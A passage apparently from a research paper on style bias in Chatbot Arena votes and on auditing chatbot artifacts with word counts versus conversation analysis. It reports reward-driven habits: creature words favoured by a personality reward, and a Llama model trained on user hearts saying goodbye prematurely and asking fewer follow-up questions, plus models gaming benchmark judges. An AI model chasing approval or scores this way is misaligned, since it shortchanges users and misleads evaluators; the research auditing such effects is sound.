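People who vote on responses may be rewarding presentation as well as content. *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, 2024) adjusted the leaderboard for this by adding differences in length, headings, bold text and lists to the Bradley–Terry calculation, so that a model's rating would depend less on how its answers looked. GPT-4o-mini fell below most of the leading models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. Arena, which runs the leaderboard, later tried adjusting for emoji and tone as well, which lowered Grok 3. The leaderboard has shown the style-adjusted ranking by default since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (2026).

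When Zilinskas and colleagues adjusted a vote-based ranking for formatting, length and language, 36 of 116 models moved by at least ten places. The new ranking didn't match independent tests of capability any better. Its correlation with a broad capability index was 0.64, compared with 0.72 for the raw votes, though with only 38 models the difference could be chance. The adjustment may remove credit for real quality along with the bias, because a longer answer can also be more complete.

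These corrections also don't account for where a feature occurs. The version in *RSI Arena* adds up length and formatting across all turns. Arena's classifier gives a whole conversation one tone label, so an assistant that praises every question could get the same label as one that is warm only when the user thanks it.

The number of turns seems to matter. In the French votes, a typical difference in the use of bold text went with 30.1% higher odds of winning after one user message, but 7.4% higher odds after several. This suggests that a single correction, estimated mainly from one-message votes, may fit longer conversations poorly. It doesn't prove that people learn to ignore bold text, because those who continue a conversation may differ from those who vote at once.

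The calculation can include anything researchers can count. A leaderboard's researchers could add "praise before the answer" or "a question after a goodbye" and estimate how much voters reward each. The second would require many more long conversations, because few of the current ones reach a goodbye.

### Would simpler counts do the job?

A sceptic could accept all this and still see no need for conversation analysis (CA), because once a program counts questions after goodbyes, the result is another benchmark score. The judge can make mistakes, and developers can train models to do well on the test. Even a score built on CA patterns can miss unwanted questions, as NC-Bench's does.

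Counting words also takes much less work, and it has already helped to trace a habit to a reward without any sequence analysis. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. An optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". OpenAI then compared training outputs with and without creature words, and found that the reward for this personality favoured the outputs with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets it checked.

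However, someone had to notice the word "goblin" before it could be counted. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked that the check include the word. OpenAI also found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate, which a raw count wouldn't show.

Simple counts can reveal differences that an LLM judge misses. In *ToolTurns* (2026), models played the user in conversations with an assistant, and the judge gave GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3 32B nearly identical overall scores. A program counted 0.98 names and other specific references per turn from GPT-4o-mini and 1.98 from Qwen3. GPT-4o-mini's questions were vaguer, which gave the judge less to criticise.

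*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Meta with three versions of a Llama model that differed only in how much the training rewarded responses likely to receive a heart from users. The share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72% with no such reward to 2.0% with a small one and 2.8% with a larger one. In the training data, messages with "bye" had been twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart. This is unusually direct evidence that a reward changed how an assistant ends its turns, although it came from counting one word rather than from turn-by-turn analysis.

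Counting the goodbyes couldn't show whether they were a mistake, so the researchers had to read the conversations. In one, the assistant answered a user's greeting with "It was nice chatting with you" and wished them a wonderful day. The two versions trained on hearts also ended their responses with about half as many follow-up questions. An auditor who counted only end-of-answer offers would have reported an improvement, although the assistant was now ending conversations before its users did. In a similar case in *Grounding Gaps*, DPO made acknowledgements more frequent but their placement less human-like.

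A word count works well for "goblin" because the word rarely belongs in an answer. "Bye", "I see" and "Would you like" are appropriate only in some places, so an auditor has to decide which places to count. CA supplies categories and positions for this, such as the turn after a sequence closer or after a refusal. Some of these are obvious without CA, and Laban and colleagues found the premature answers by using categories from earlier research on language models. CA probably adds most where the same words can serve different purposes, as when "ok" might accept an offer or end the conversation.

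Nobody seems to have directly compared text counts with reading sequences as ways to find artifacts. Researchers could plant known artifacts in a set of logs, some tied to particular words and others to particular positions. One team would search using text counts and another by reading sequences, each for the same number of hours. The researchers could then compare how many artifacts each team found and how many false alarms it raised.
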